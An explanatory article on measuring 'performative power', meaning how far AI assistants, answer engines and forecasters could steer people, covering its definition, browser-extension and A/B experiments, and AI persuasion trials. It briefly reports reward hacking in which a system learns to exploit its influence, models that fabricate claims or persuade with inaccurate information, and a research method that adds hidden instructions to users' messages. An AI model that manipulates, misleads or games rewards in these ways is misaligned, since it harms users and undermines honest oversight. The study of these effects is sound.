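# Measuring how far AI assistants, answer engines and forecasters steer people, and whether the measure can serve safety

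## What is a predictor's power to steer people?

An AI assistant is a conversational service, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that answers questions, gives advice and sometimes carries out tasks for its user. An answer engine searches the web and returns a written answer instead of a list of links. A forecaster is a person, institution or program that publishes probabilities or estimates of future events, such as a central bank or a navigation app that estimates travel times. People act on the output of all three. If an assistant's operator (the company that runs it) changes how it answers questions about mortgages, some users may take out different mortgages, and the change can reach every user at about the same time.

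In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) proposed a way to measure this kind of influence for digital platforms, chiefly sites that recommend videos or rank content. Two newer questions are whether the measure makes sense for assistants, answer engines and forecasters, and whether regulators or AI developers could use it to decide which systems need closer supervision.

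AI assistants and answer engines already have very large audiences. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's Adam Fry put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion users, up from one billion two months earlier (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). He also put its search-like queries at roughly a fifth of Google's volume, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out that OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two. Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Google's AI Mode, an answer engine, had more than a billion monthly users by July, according to the company's chief executive (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Its AI Overviews, the written summaries above ordinary search results, reached more than 2.5 billion people by May (Fortune, 2026).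 These are the companies' own counts, and they overlap, since one person may use several services. Forecasters' audiences are harder to count because many people hear the forecast second-hand, from a newspaper or a bank.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Performative prediction is prediction that changes the outcomes or people it is about. A traffic forecast can change the traffic, whereas a weather forecast does not change the rain. If a navigation app that most drivers in a city use predicts a clear road, drivers switch to that road and fill it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives this as an example of a self-negating prediction. A prediction can also be self-fulfilling, as when a video site displays a video prominently because it predicts that a visitor will like it, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

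In the traffic case, suppose a road would have a 30-minute delay if the app predicted none, and each minute of predicted delay keeps enough drivers away to cut the real delay by half a minute. A prediction of 10 minutes then leads to a delay of 25, and a prediction of 30 leads to a delay of 15. Only a prediction of 20 comes true. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that there is always a forecast that comes true after people react to it, as long as the outcome lies within a fixed range and varies continuously with the forecast. The 20-minute forecast is perfectly accurate, yet it makes the delay ten minutes shorter than a forecast of no delay would, so a good accuracy record is no evidence that a forecaster lacks influence.

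The economist Oskar Morgenstern had already argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would change the economy it described, and he concluded that economic forecasting was impossible. The 1954 results refute that conclusion, at least in principle. Morgenstern also observed that the strength of the effect depends on who is forecasting, and that a monopoly forecaster has more of it than one among several competitors. The 1954 results don't contradict this observation, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner take it up. A second traffic app, for example, would take some of the drivers, so each app's predictions would shift the traffic less.

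Morgenstern considered a single central forecast about a whole economy. Machine learning systems usually make a separate prediction for each person, and their aggregate effect is the sum of many individual responses. Assistants tailor their output even more, since they write each answer for one user's question. Much of what they write is advice or explanation, which is a prediction only in a loose sense, but the measure still applies because performative power requires only a system that the operator can change and people who may respond to the change.

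### The definition

Hardt and colleagues define performative power, P, as follows:

P = sup_{f ∈ F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u ∈ U} E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ]

U is the population under study, and |U| is the number of people in it. For each person u, z(u) is data on what that person believes or does under the current system. The action set F contains the alternative versions of the system assumed to be available to the operator, and f is one of them. What the same person would believe or do if the operator deployed f is z_f(u), which statisticians call a potential outcome. Nobody can observe the same person under both the current system and f at once, so estimating P is a problem of causal inference.

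The function dist gives the distance between two outcomes. E is the expected value, needed because a person's response is partly random. Dividing the sum by |U| gives the average over the population. The supremum, sup, is the largest average that any version in F could produce (strictly, the smallest number that none of those averages exceeds). The formula therefore measures how far the operator could move people, on average, by deploying the alternative version that moves them most.

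Nobody can try every version in practice, but measuring the effect of any single f gives a lower bound on P, because the largest effect must be at least as big. The investigator does not need a model of the market or knowledge of what the operator is trying to achieve. This is a large advantage when studying companies that do not publish their objectives, but it also means that P carries no information about motive.

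The expected distance can be above zero even when a new version of the predictor has no effect, because users' choices can be partly random. For example, a user might settle a yes/no question by flipping a coin. Two independent flips disagree half the time, so the expected distance between this user's outcomes under the old and new versions could be 0.5 even if the new version had no effect. The problem goes away if z(u) records the user's probability of choosing each option, as it does when Hardt and colleagues apply the definition to ranked content. Anyone who applies the definition to assistants will have to make a similar choice, because assistants' answers also vary from one run to the next.

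### Net change and individual change

Suppose 100 users of an assistant each face a yes/no decision, such as whether to refinance a loan. Under the current version, 50 would decide yes and 50 no. A new version would move 10 people from yes to no and another 10 from no to yes. The net change is zero, but 20 people would decide differently. If each reversal counts as a distance of 1 and each unchanged decision as 0, the average individual change is 20/100, or 0.2. This average is the quantity inside the supremum, so P is at least 0.2, and higher if another permitted version would move more people.

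The net change can never exceed the average individual change. Hardt and colleagues prove this for populations in general, measuring the net change by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of movement that would turn one distribution of outcomes into another. Moving every person from their old outcome to their new one is one way to turn the old distribution into the new one, so the least movement needed cannot be greater than that. In the loan example, the two distributions are identical, so the distance is zero.

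The two quantities can differ by the maximum possible amount. If an analyst knows only that half of the users decide yes under each version, the average individual change might be 0, with nobody affected, or 1, with all 100 people reversing their decisions. Even a well-run randomised trial that compares the share of yes answers in two groups would show a difference of zero in both cases. This matters for personalised systems because an assistant that adapts its advice to each user can easily push different users in opposite directions.

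An average also hides how the change is spread across people. It is 0.2 whether 20 of 100 people completely reverse a decision or all 100 become 20 percentage points less sure of it. Someone worried about a few very susceptible users would want the distribution as well as the mean.

P does not distinguish helpful steering from harmful steering. If the ten people who moved to no were about to sign a fraudulent contract, the new version helped them, but their moves count towards P just as harmful ones would. Hardt and colleagues explicitly distinguish power from harm. They treat a high value as a flag for "potential for harm to users" that merits investigation, and hold that concluding there is harm requires further argument about what the outcomes mean for the people concerned.

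### Four choices that fix the meaning

A value of P means nothing until someone has specified the population, the outcome, the distance and the action set.

A predictor's measured power depends on the population over which it is averaged. Suppose the 100 users above live in a town of 1,000 people and the other 900 never use the assistant. Averaged over the town, the same update produces a change of 0.02. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that power over a population is at least the power over a subgroup multiplied by that subgroup's share, provided that one person's response does not depend on what other people are shown. The population can also be made up of people other than users, such as those who make videos for a site and change a video's length or description to suit the ranking. It can also be made up of events. Hardt and colleagues apply the definition to a 2015 study of search advertising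 by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam, in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display. The unit there is a single search, so a person who searches a thousand times is counted a thousand times.

The same study shows that the apparent size of an effect depends on how the outcome is expressed. The move raised the click rate by 0.0048, which is a 21% increase because the click rate in the second slot was only about 2.3%. For an assistant, the outcome might be the opinion a user reports straight after a conversation, the opinion the same user reports a month later, or a vote. An assistant could have a large effect on the opinion reported straight after the conversation and no effect on the vote.

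The choice of distance can change the score even when behaviour stays the same. For ranked content, Hardt and colleagues add up the absolute changes across all the options a viewer has. By that rule, a person who switches from yes to no counts twice, once for the lost yes and once for the gained no, so the loan example scores 0.4 instead of 0.2. Using a cut-off can also change the result. A user whose confidence in a claim goes from 48% to 52% has moved 4 points, and one who goes from 60% to 90% has moved 30. But if we record only which side of 50% each user is on, the first counts as a complete change and the second as no change.

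The action set F is probably the hardest of the four to settle for an AI assistant. Adding versions to F can raise P but never lower it. If F contains only small changes of wording, P will be modest. If F includes versions that covertly promote a product or are free to lie, P will be larger, but it will reflect things an honest operator would not do. If F includes switching the service off, P may reflect how much people depend on the assistant more than how far its answers can steer them. F is usually restricted to versions the operator is permitted to deploy, which leaves open whether permission depends on the law, the operator's published policies or commercial sense.

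A theoretical result in *Performative Power* shows how much this can matter. In its model, people incur costs to meet the threshold a firm sets for accepting them. A monopolist has power because people will bear costs up to the value of the service minus the value of their best alternative. With two firms offering perfect substitutes, each firm's power falls to zero, because competition has already driven both to the lowest threshold they can set without making a loss. A firm that raised its threshold would lose its applicants to the rival, whose threshold has not moved. Lowering it would cause a loss, and the action set excludes loss-making choices.

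The theorem gives a reason to expect competition between assistants to reduce their steering capacity, which is performative power as applied to an assistant, answer engine or forecaster. Usage does shift quickly between assistants. Rijo cites estimates by the measurement firm Comscore that ChatGPT's share of US prompts to seven assistants fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30% (Comscore disclosed neither panel sizes nor margins of error). But the theorem gives little reason to expect competition to reduce steering capacity to zero, because the applicants in its model can see both thresholds. A person who asks one assistant about a medicine seldom sees what another would have answered, and can't switch because of a slant they haven't noticed.

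### Why this might matter for safety

The most obvious concern is scale. P is an average, so multiplying it by the size of the population gives the total change. An update that altered one decision for one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users would alter 1.2 million decisions, but a trial with a few thousand participants would not detect an effect that small.

When many people use the same adviser, their errors also stop being independent. Suppose 1,000 people each consult a different adviser, and each adviser is independently wrong 5% of the time. On a typical question, about 50 people get bad advice, almost never fewer than 25 or more than 75, and the rest can correct them. If all 1,000 consult a single adviser with the same error rate, the long-run average is still 50, but everyone gets bad advice on one question in twenty and no one does on the rest. Real assistants fall somewhere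 between these two cases, since their answers vary with the user and the phrasing. Finding out how close they come to the second case takes separate evidence, because performative power measures the response to a change of system, not the accuracy of the answers.

An operator might also exploit its influence deliberately, for money or for political ends. If developers optimise a system for some measure of success, and steering users raises the score, the system might come to exploit its influence without anyone having decided that it should. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point to work by Pan and colleagues (2024) on generative models in which feedback of this kind encourages reward hacking, where the model raises its score in ways its designers did not want, with side effects that accuracy tests don't detect.

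### Capacity, use and incentive

These worries conflate having the capacity to steer people, using it, and intending to use it. P measures the capacity, which is the largest average change in people's behaviour that the operator could bring about, whether or not it ever does. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the same definition can measure past use if one replaces the supremum with the single action the operator took and asks how far people's behaviour differs from what it would have been otherwise. An operator can also use the capacity unintentionally. For example, a routine update that happens to make an assistant more pessimistic about house prices may change a great many decisions, even if nobody at the company was thinking about house prices.

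The incentive to steer people depends on what the operator gains from it, or on what the training process rewards. Hardt and colleagues distinguish two ways a platform can improve its predictions. It can learn, by fitting its model more closely to what people already want, or it can steer, by shifting people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. Their example of steering is a platform that rewards video makers for consistency, which makes audiences more predictable. A theorem in the same paper shows that a firm's performative power limits its gain from steering, so a firm with no such power gains nothing from steering. High power makes steering possible, but whether steering is profitable depends on the business model, and business models change faster than audiences do. Rijo reports that Pichai, in October 2026, described Google's approach to AI in Search as building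 the experience first, "followed by monetization". If payment comes to depend on what users buy, the incentive to steer them will grow even if P stays the same.

Different combinations of capacity and incentive call for different responses. A public forecasting office may have a great deal of capacity to steer people and no reward for doing so, so the main danger is an honest mistake that everybody follows. A small shopping assistant that depends on commissions may have a strong incentive to steer people but few users. A large assistant paid by commission has both the capacity and the incentive. An estimate of its P would cap the average change it could cause with the versions in the action set, but an investigator would still need its contracts and training objectives to judge how likely it was to try.

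## How could this power be measured for an AI assistant?

Hardt and colleagues first estimated performative power without running an experiment. They applied a method they call discrete display design to a published estimate of how much an advertisement's position affects its clicks. The method suits any service that scores items and shows the top scorers in a fixed set of slots, as search engines and video sites do.

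Suppose such a service has two slots. The action set contains every change to the scores up to the size of the widest gap between any user's top two items, so at least one change can swap the top two for every user at once. P is at least as large as the effect of that swap, so the 0.0048 clicks per display from the search-advertising study above is a lower bound on P.

The advertising study compared single displays, whereas P concerns a change that reaches the whole population together. To get from one to the other, Hardt and colleagues assume no interference, which means that what one person sees has no effect on what another person does. That is reasonable for clicks on advertisements, since people rarely see each other's clicks. It is harder to justify for an assistant's advice, because people pass advice on.

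### The Powermeter experiment

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports an experiment designed to measure performative power directly. The problem came from the European Commission's case against Google, which ended in a €2.42 billion fine in 2017. The Commission found that Google had demoted rival shopping-comparison services in its results while displaying its own prominently. A central point of dispute was how many clicks the rivals lost as a result.

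The researchers wrote a Chrome browser extension called Powermeter. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, picked an arrangement at random and revealed the page. On Google it either left the page unchanged, swapped two of the top three results, hid the shopping boxes, hid the shopping boxes and the advertisements, or hid both and swapped the top two results. A participant who reloaded the page or repeated the search saw the same arrangement. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms.

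Between September 2023 and January 2024, the study recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 volunteers. The researchers dropped each person's first four days and any pages whose layout the extension could not read reliably, which left 45,625 clicks. The first result had a click rate of 43% in Google's own order. Moving it down one place cut the rate to 24%, which the paper's headline figure gives as a 42% fall (the rounded rates give 44%). Moving it down two places cut the rate by more than half, or 27 percentage points. The largest effect, a 66% cut, came from combining a one-place drop with advertisements and shopping boxes. That figure is based on the 3.2% of clicks where Google displayed a shopping box. Its baseline is a page stripped of boxes and advertisements, because the extension could hide material but not add any.

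To turn these figures into a bound on P, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give each search an outcome of 1 if the user clicks the result that Google originally ranked first, and 0 otherwise. They define the performativity gap, δ(a), as the share of 1s under arrangement a minus the share under Google's own arrangement. Their theorem, with the absolute value that appears in its proof but not in its published statement, is

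P ≥ sup_{a ∈ A} |δ(a)|

where A is the set of arrangements. The absolute value matters because demoting a result makes δ negative, while P can never be negative. The inequality is another case of the rule that the net change can't exceed the average individual change. Swapping the first and third results gave δ = −0.27, so P is at least 0.27 for these participants' Google searches. The bound also avoids the coin-flip problem described earlier, because chance differences between individual outcomes cancel out when one compares the two shares.

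The sample was small, at 85 people, and the researchers recruited them by approaching people they trusted, in person or by email. The extension randomised every search, so each participant served as their own comparison, which makes the estimates fairly precise for these 85. Even many more clicks from them would not establish how everyone else searches. One encouraging outside check is the Commission's decision, which reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in the UK. Bing supplied only about 600 searches, and the apparently larger effect there is too uncertain to rely on.

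Randomising by search also requires that one rearranged page does not change how a person uses the next, which is plausible when the swaps are small. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the evidence in the Commission's case, had to stop after a week because users reacted to the drop in quality. Such reactions make it hard to estimate the largest possible effect, because the versions with the largest effects may be the ones that people will not tolerate in a trial.

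Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then estimate how much of a rival shopping site's traffic Google could redirect. They assume that 80% of the site's referrals come from Google, and that 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results. They take the average loss in those positions to be 53%, reducing the 66% figure by a fifth because the effect is probably smaller in second place. Multiplying the three percentages gives about 30% of the site's traffic. The first is close to a figure in the Commission's decision, but the second is only illustrative. An estimate for an assistant would multiply in the same way, but use the share of decisions that people take to the assistant instead of the share of traffic.

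### The closest work on AI

No published study appears to have estimated performative power for a conversational assistant. The closest experiment concerns an answer engine. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) used a Chrome extension to remove AI Overviews from the search pages of a random group of American users, moving the other results up to fill the space. Over two weeks, the 770 people in the two main groups made 70,132 searches. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose overviews were hidden. The share of searches without any outside click was 72% with the overview and 54% without it. On searches that triggered no overview, the groups behaved alike, as they should if the extension changed nothing else. Agarwal and Sen put the loss of clicks at 38% in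 their draft and 39.8% in a later article.

They do not use the term performative power, but their result converts easily to it. If the outcome is whether a search ends without a click to an outside site, P is at least 0.18 for searches that trigger an overview. About 42% of searches triggered one, so P is at least roughly 0.08 over all searches.

This is the effect of showing a written answer instead of none. It is still unknown how far Google could steer people by choosing one answer over another, such as an overview that favours index funds over one that favours annuities. For an assistant, the effect of that choice matters more.

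The experiment also shows that it matters how noticeable the change is. More than 95% of people in the two main groups either noticed no change or were unsure. In a third group, the extension sent every search to Google's AI Mode. Many of these people dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get round the change, so Agarwal and Sen treat this group's results as exploratory.

Agarwal and Sen's data can also be used to check a cheaper method, which compares pages that happen to have an overview with pages that don't. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used this method and found that people clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. But the two kinds of page may answer different kinds of question, which could distort the comparison. Among Agarwal and Sen's users with ordinary Google, searches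 with an overview ended without an outside click 22 percentage points more often than searches without one. The randomised estimate was 18 points, so the simple comparison overstated the effect by about a fifth, a modest error that could not have been measured without the experiment.

### Choosing the users, outcome, versions and baseline

An investigator has to fix the population before the assistant can affect who is in it. If a study of loan advice counts only conversations about loans, one version of the assistant may encourage more people to raise the subject than another, so that the two groups contain different kinds of people. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports such an effect from a three-week trial, with logs from 1,015 people who used a chatbot that affirmed them, one that contradicted them, or a balanced one. Participants asked the balanced chatbot subjective personal questions at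 a rate of 4.4%, compared with 5.4% for the affirming version and 5.5% for the contradicting one. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, a trial of two chatbot personas, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by sorting users by their opening message, which each user wrote before seeing any reply.

The outcome is harder to observe than for a search engine, because most decisions that follow a conversation happen elsewhere. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 317 stored interactions and found 67 episodes about a purchase. The user wrote more about the purchase in only 18 of them, and the records did not include transactions. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, observed more by linking volunteers' browsing records to their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. After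 an assistant recommended a brand that a user had not recently looked at, the chance that the user searched for it within a week was 4.3 percentage points higher than in the same user's earlier weeks. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, which runs the volunteer panel. They acknowledge that, because nobody randomised the recommendations, users who were already becoming interested in a brand during the conversation could produce the same pattern.

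Beliefs are easier to collect, since a researcher can ask people about them before and after a conversation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures both beliefs and behaviour. It reports changes of belief as odds ratios, which an investigator would have to convert to percentage-point differences to calculate P. An odds ratio of 1.5 can mean a rise in agreement from 50% to 60%, or only from 5% to about 7%, depending on how many people would have agreed anyway.

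The system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives the model before any conversation starts, is probably the most practical thing to vary between versions of an assistant. Search results can be swapped in a ranking, but an assistant's answer has no slots, and there is no obvious way to define the size of a change in wording. The two chatbots in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) differed only in their system prompts, one of which encouraged more flattering behaviour. An operator could deploy a change like that to everyone within hours, so it is fair to include it in the action set. Investigators could list prompts that tell the model, for example, to name a different product first, state the same advice more confidently or leave out a caveat. They could justify each prompt by showing that the operator's published rules permit it. They would also have to check that each prompt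 changes the answers, because a model may not follow an instruction.

The definition compares each version with the current system, but many trials use another baseline. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* uses a static card of information, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* includes a group with no chatbot. The choice of baseline can determine whether a trial finds an effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a sponsored product 26.8% of the time when a chatbot simply listed sponsored items first. That was significantly more often than chance, but not significantly more often than the 22.4% rate among people who used a search page with sponsored placements. In *LLMs as Oracles*, comparing only the affirming and contradicting chatbots would have shown a gap of 0.1 percentage points, even though each differed from the balanced version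 by at least one point.

### Who can run the test

Operators are in the best position to measure this power because they can randomly assign users to different versions during ordinary product testing (an A/B test). In a published trial by Li and colleagues, the Singapore-based platform Agnes AI gave 4,865 new users a warm, expressive persona and 4,721 a concise, neutral one for 18 days, with the same underlying model. Users of the warm persona had 24.2% more exchanges with it and created 12.3% more files. These figures measure use and don't show whether the persona changed what anyone believed or bought. An operator also decides which outcomes to record and which results to publish, so outsiders depend on its goodwill or on legal rights to access the data.

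Researchers can use browser extensions to run experiments without the operator's cooperation. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to building these extensions for social media. Such experiments can measure more than clicks. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used an extension to reorder political posts on X as people scrolled, and measured their feelings about political opponents. For chat assistants, researchers have so far mostly added material around the answers. *GPTFootprint* (2025) put a side panel about environmental costs next to ChatGPT for seven days, and *Safety Nudges* (2026) displayed safety notices in chatbots during the second week of a two-week study.

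Rewriting the answer itself would be harder because the operator's server keeps the original in the conversation history. The assistant's next reply might then contradict the text on the user's screen. An extension could instead add a hidden instruction to the user's message. The assistant would then produce the altered answer, and the history would stay consistent. Neither method reaches people who use the assistant's phone app. Extensions also lose participants quickly. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a trial on Facebook, X and Reddit, 17,095 people installed the extension and 9,386 kept it for at least a week.

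In a recruited trial, researchers build their own chatbot on a commercial model and pay people to talk to it. They control exactly which version people use and can ask participants anything. But the conversations may differ from ordinary ones. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, they lasted between two and a half and four minutes, and participants could earn a bonus for being engaged and staying on topic, whereas a user at home might have skimmed the answer. Longer trials come closer to normal use. In the 28-day trial described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), 981 people used different configurations of ChatGPT.

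When a product launches in some places before others, researchers can estimate its effect without running an experiment. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used the American launch of AI Overviews to estimate their effect on visits to Wikipedia, comparing English articles with articles in other languages. Only some readers of English Wikipedia are in the United States, and Google showed overviews for only some searches, so the estimate understates the effect on searches that did show one. Researchers could use the same method if a new version of an assistant reached some countries weeks before others. But a new version usually changes many things at once, so it would be hard to tell which change influenced people.

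Outages provide an even cruder measure. Economists have compared trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times, but an outage is the switched-off version discussed earlier, so the comparison measures traders' dependence on ChatGPT more than its steering of them.

The best way to measure how far an assistant could shift people's choice of loan, for example, would be for its operator to run an A/B test and link the results to a later survey or to purchase records. Without the operator's help, the most practical substitute is probably a trial with recruited participants lasting several weeks, because researchers can change the assistant's answers and measure beliefs as well as behaviour.

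### Why the result is a lower bound

A test of one version gives only a lower bound on P. Powermeter's one-place swap gave a bound of 0.19, and its two-place swap raised it to 0.27. An untested arrangement might raise it further. A small effect in a trial is therefore weak evidence that an operator lacks power, since the researchers may not have tested the versions that steer people most.

Testing many versions helps but introduces a new error. Even if none of 20 versions has an effect, the largest of the 20 measured effects will typically be about two standard errors from zero by chance. The usual remedy is to pick the version with the largest measured effect in one sample and measure it again in a new sample.

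The bound is also loose because a trial measures only the distance between two distributions of outcomes (the Wasserstein distance), not the average individual change, which can be much larger. In Powermeter, the first result's click rate fell from 43% to 24%, so the outcome changed on at least 19% of searches. But if no search would have led to a click under both arrangements, the outcome changed on 43% + 24% = 67% of them. The click rates alone are compatible with any figure from 19% to 67%.

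Splitting the sample into groups can reveal some of the changes that cancel out in the overall share. Suppose a new version raises the share of under-40s who refinance from 50% to 60% and lowers it among an equal number of older users from 50% to 40%. The overall share stays at 50%, but the two groups' absolute changes average 10 points, which is a valid and much better lower bound. Researchers should choose the groups before looking at the results, because random noise makes absolute differences look larger than they are, especially in small groups.

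### Sample size

The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group of a two-group trial is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who say yes under each version. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For a shift from 50% to 51%, n is about 39,000. Because the difference is squared, a shift a tenth as large needs a hundred times as many people, or 3.9 million per group. A trial with 500 people in each group can reliably detect only shifts from 50% of about 9 points or more.

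Most of the trials described above have sample sizes closer to 500 than to 39,000. Companies can run much larger trials. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports experiments on an online retail platform with between 44,000 and 13.7 million consumers. Perhaps only the companies that operate AI assistants can detect the effects that matter most across a billion users.

Researchers can reduce the number of people a trial needs in two ways. They can randomise the same person many times, as Powermeter did, but this works only for decisions that people make often, unlike choosing a mortgage. They can also ask about a belief before the conversation as well as after it, and adjust for the earlier answer. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment removes 64% of the variance, and a trial that would have needed 39,000 people per group needs about 14,000.

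### Interference and slow effects

A larger sample does not help if people in the trial affect one another. Suppose an assistant recommends the same restaurant to 50 people in a trial, and all of them go. If it recommended the restaurant to every user in the city, the restaurant would fill up and most of them would have to eat elsewhere, so the trial would exaggerate the effect of a full launch. With a political claim, the trial would probably understate the effect. People who hear the claim from the assistant repeat it to friends in the comparison group, which narrows the gap between the groups. After a full launch, people would also hear the claim from many of their friends, which may be more convincing than hearing it from the assistant alone. When this interference is strong, the measured effect is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

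Researchers can reduce the problem by assigning everyone in a town, school or company to the same version. This requires more participants because people in the same place resemble each other, so each additional person provides less new information. With towns of 1,000 participants and a correlation of 0.01 between people in the same town, the required sample grows about elevenfold. The trial that needed 39,000 people per group would need about 430,000, or 430 towns per group.

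Versions can also interfere with each other within one person's use. If an assistant remembers earlier conversations, the effect of one version may carry over into the next, so it is risky to switch versions from message to message as Powermeter did from search to search. Assigning each person to one version for the whole trial avoids this, but loses much of the precision that let Powermeter use only 85 people.

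Some effects take time to appear. In the Agnes AI trial, the warm persona's effect on how often people came back and how varied their requests were grew over the 18 days, while its effect on the files they created stayed about the same. *LLMs as Oracles* found no sign that the gaps between its three chatbots widened or narrowed over three weeks. Neither trial was long enough to show what happens after six months, when users may trust an assistant more or have learned to discount its habits. An operator could find out by keeping a small random group of users on the old version for that long and comparing them with everyone else. This would be harder in a trial with recruited participants, because people drop out, and those who dislike a version are likely to drop out first.

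## How much do assistants change what people believe?

Most of the large randomised trials of AI persuasion concern political opinions. In nearly all of them, researchers instruct the model to change participants' minds and pay participants to talk to it. These trials measure how far an operator could shift people's opinions if its assistant argued for a position and users kept talking to it. There is much less evidence on assistants in ordinary use, and in politics at least it points to smaller effects.

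Gausen's talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* covers research at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI. Gausen defines influence as an AI system convincing people to believe, do or feel something they otherwise would not have. Like performative power, this definition compares two potential outcomes. Gausen argues that automated tests can show whether a model writes persuasive arguments, but only trials with people can show whether the arguments work.

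### Models with instructions to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK took part in experiments with 19 language models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points towards the position it argued for. GPT-4.5 moved them 10.5 points and xAI's Grok-3 9.1. In a follow-up to the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

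The most informative result on steering capacity may be a comparison between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o. The two were probably about the same size, but OpenAI had given them different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers. With the same kinds of instructions, the newer version moved people 3.5 points further. By the study's fitted trend, ten times as much computing in the main stage of training would add only 1.6 points. An ordinary update can therefore change how persuasive an assistant is.

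Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would change a participant's mind most. Picking replies this way raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

The models persuaded people mostly by supplying a lot of information. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. But the instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence also made their claims less accurate. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, the share was 62% under that instruction and 78% under the others.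 The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to fabricate information made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. The researchers estimated that a model with every setting chosen to maximise persuasion would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

It is less certain how much the conversation itself contributes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and that a conversation with the model moved them 2.9 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The British trials were larger and so much more likely to detect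 a three-point difference, but conversation's advantage may not hold for every subject and country.

Choice of candidate is a harder test of persuasion, since many voters have already made up their minds. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that about six minutes of conversation in the American trial shifted preferences by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. Stated voting intentions also shifted. In Canada, people who talked to the model supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who talked to the one supporting Pierre Poilievre. The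 equivalent gaps in the United States were 3.1 points for Kamala Harris and 2.2 for Donald Trump.

These gaps compare two models persuading people in opposite directions, so they overstate the effect either would have compared with a neutral assistant. The pro-Carney model added 5.0 points to his vote, measured against participants' answers before the conversation. The gap between two versions still gives a lower bound on P. If their average outcomes differ by d, at least one must differ from the current version by d/2 or more, whatever the current version's average outcome. The 8.4-point gap therefore implies that P is at least 0.042 for the Canadian participants' stated votes, but only if the action set includes both partisan models. An operator whose published rules forbid campaigning could reasonably object to including them.

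Roughly a third of the effect on voters remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it is unclear whether the effects would appear in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

Newer models are more persuasive still. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders, across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first two of its four experiments, the AI moved people's views on British policy questions by about 14 points. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved them by 8.3 points, despite paid preparation and cash prizes. When the researchers limited the AI to messages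 of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received coaching. The limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

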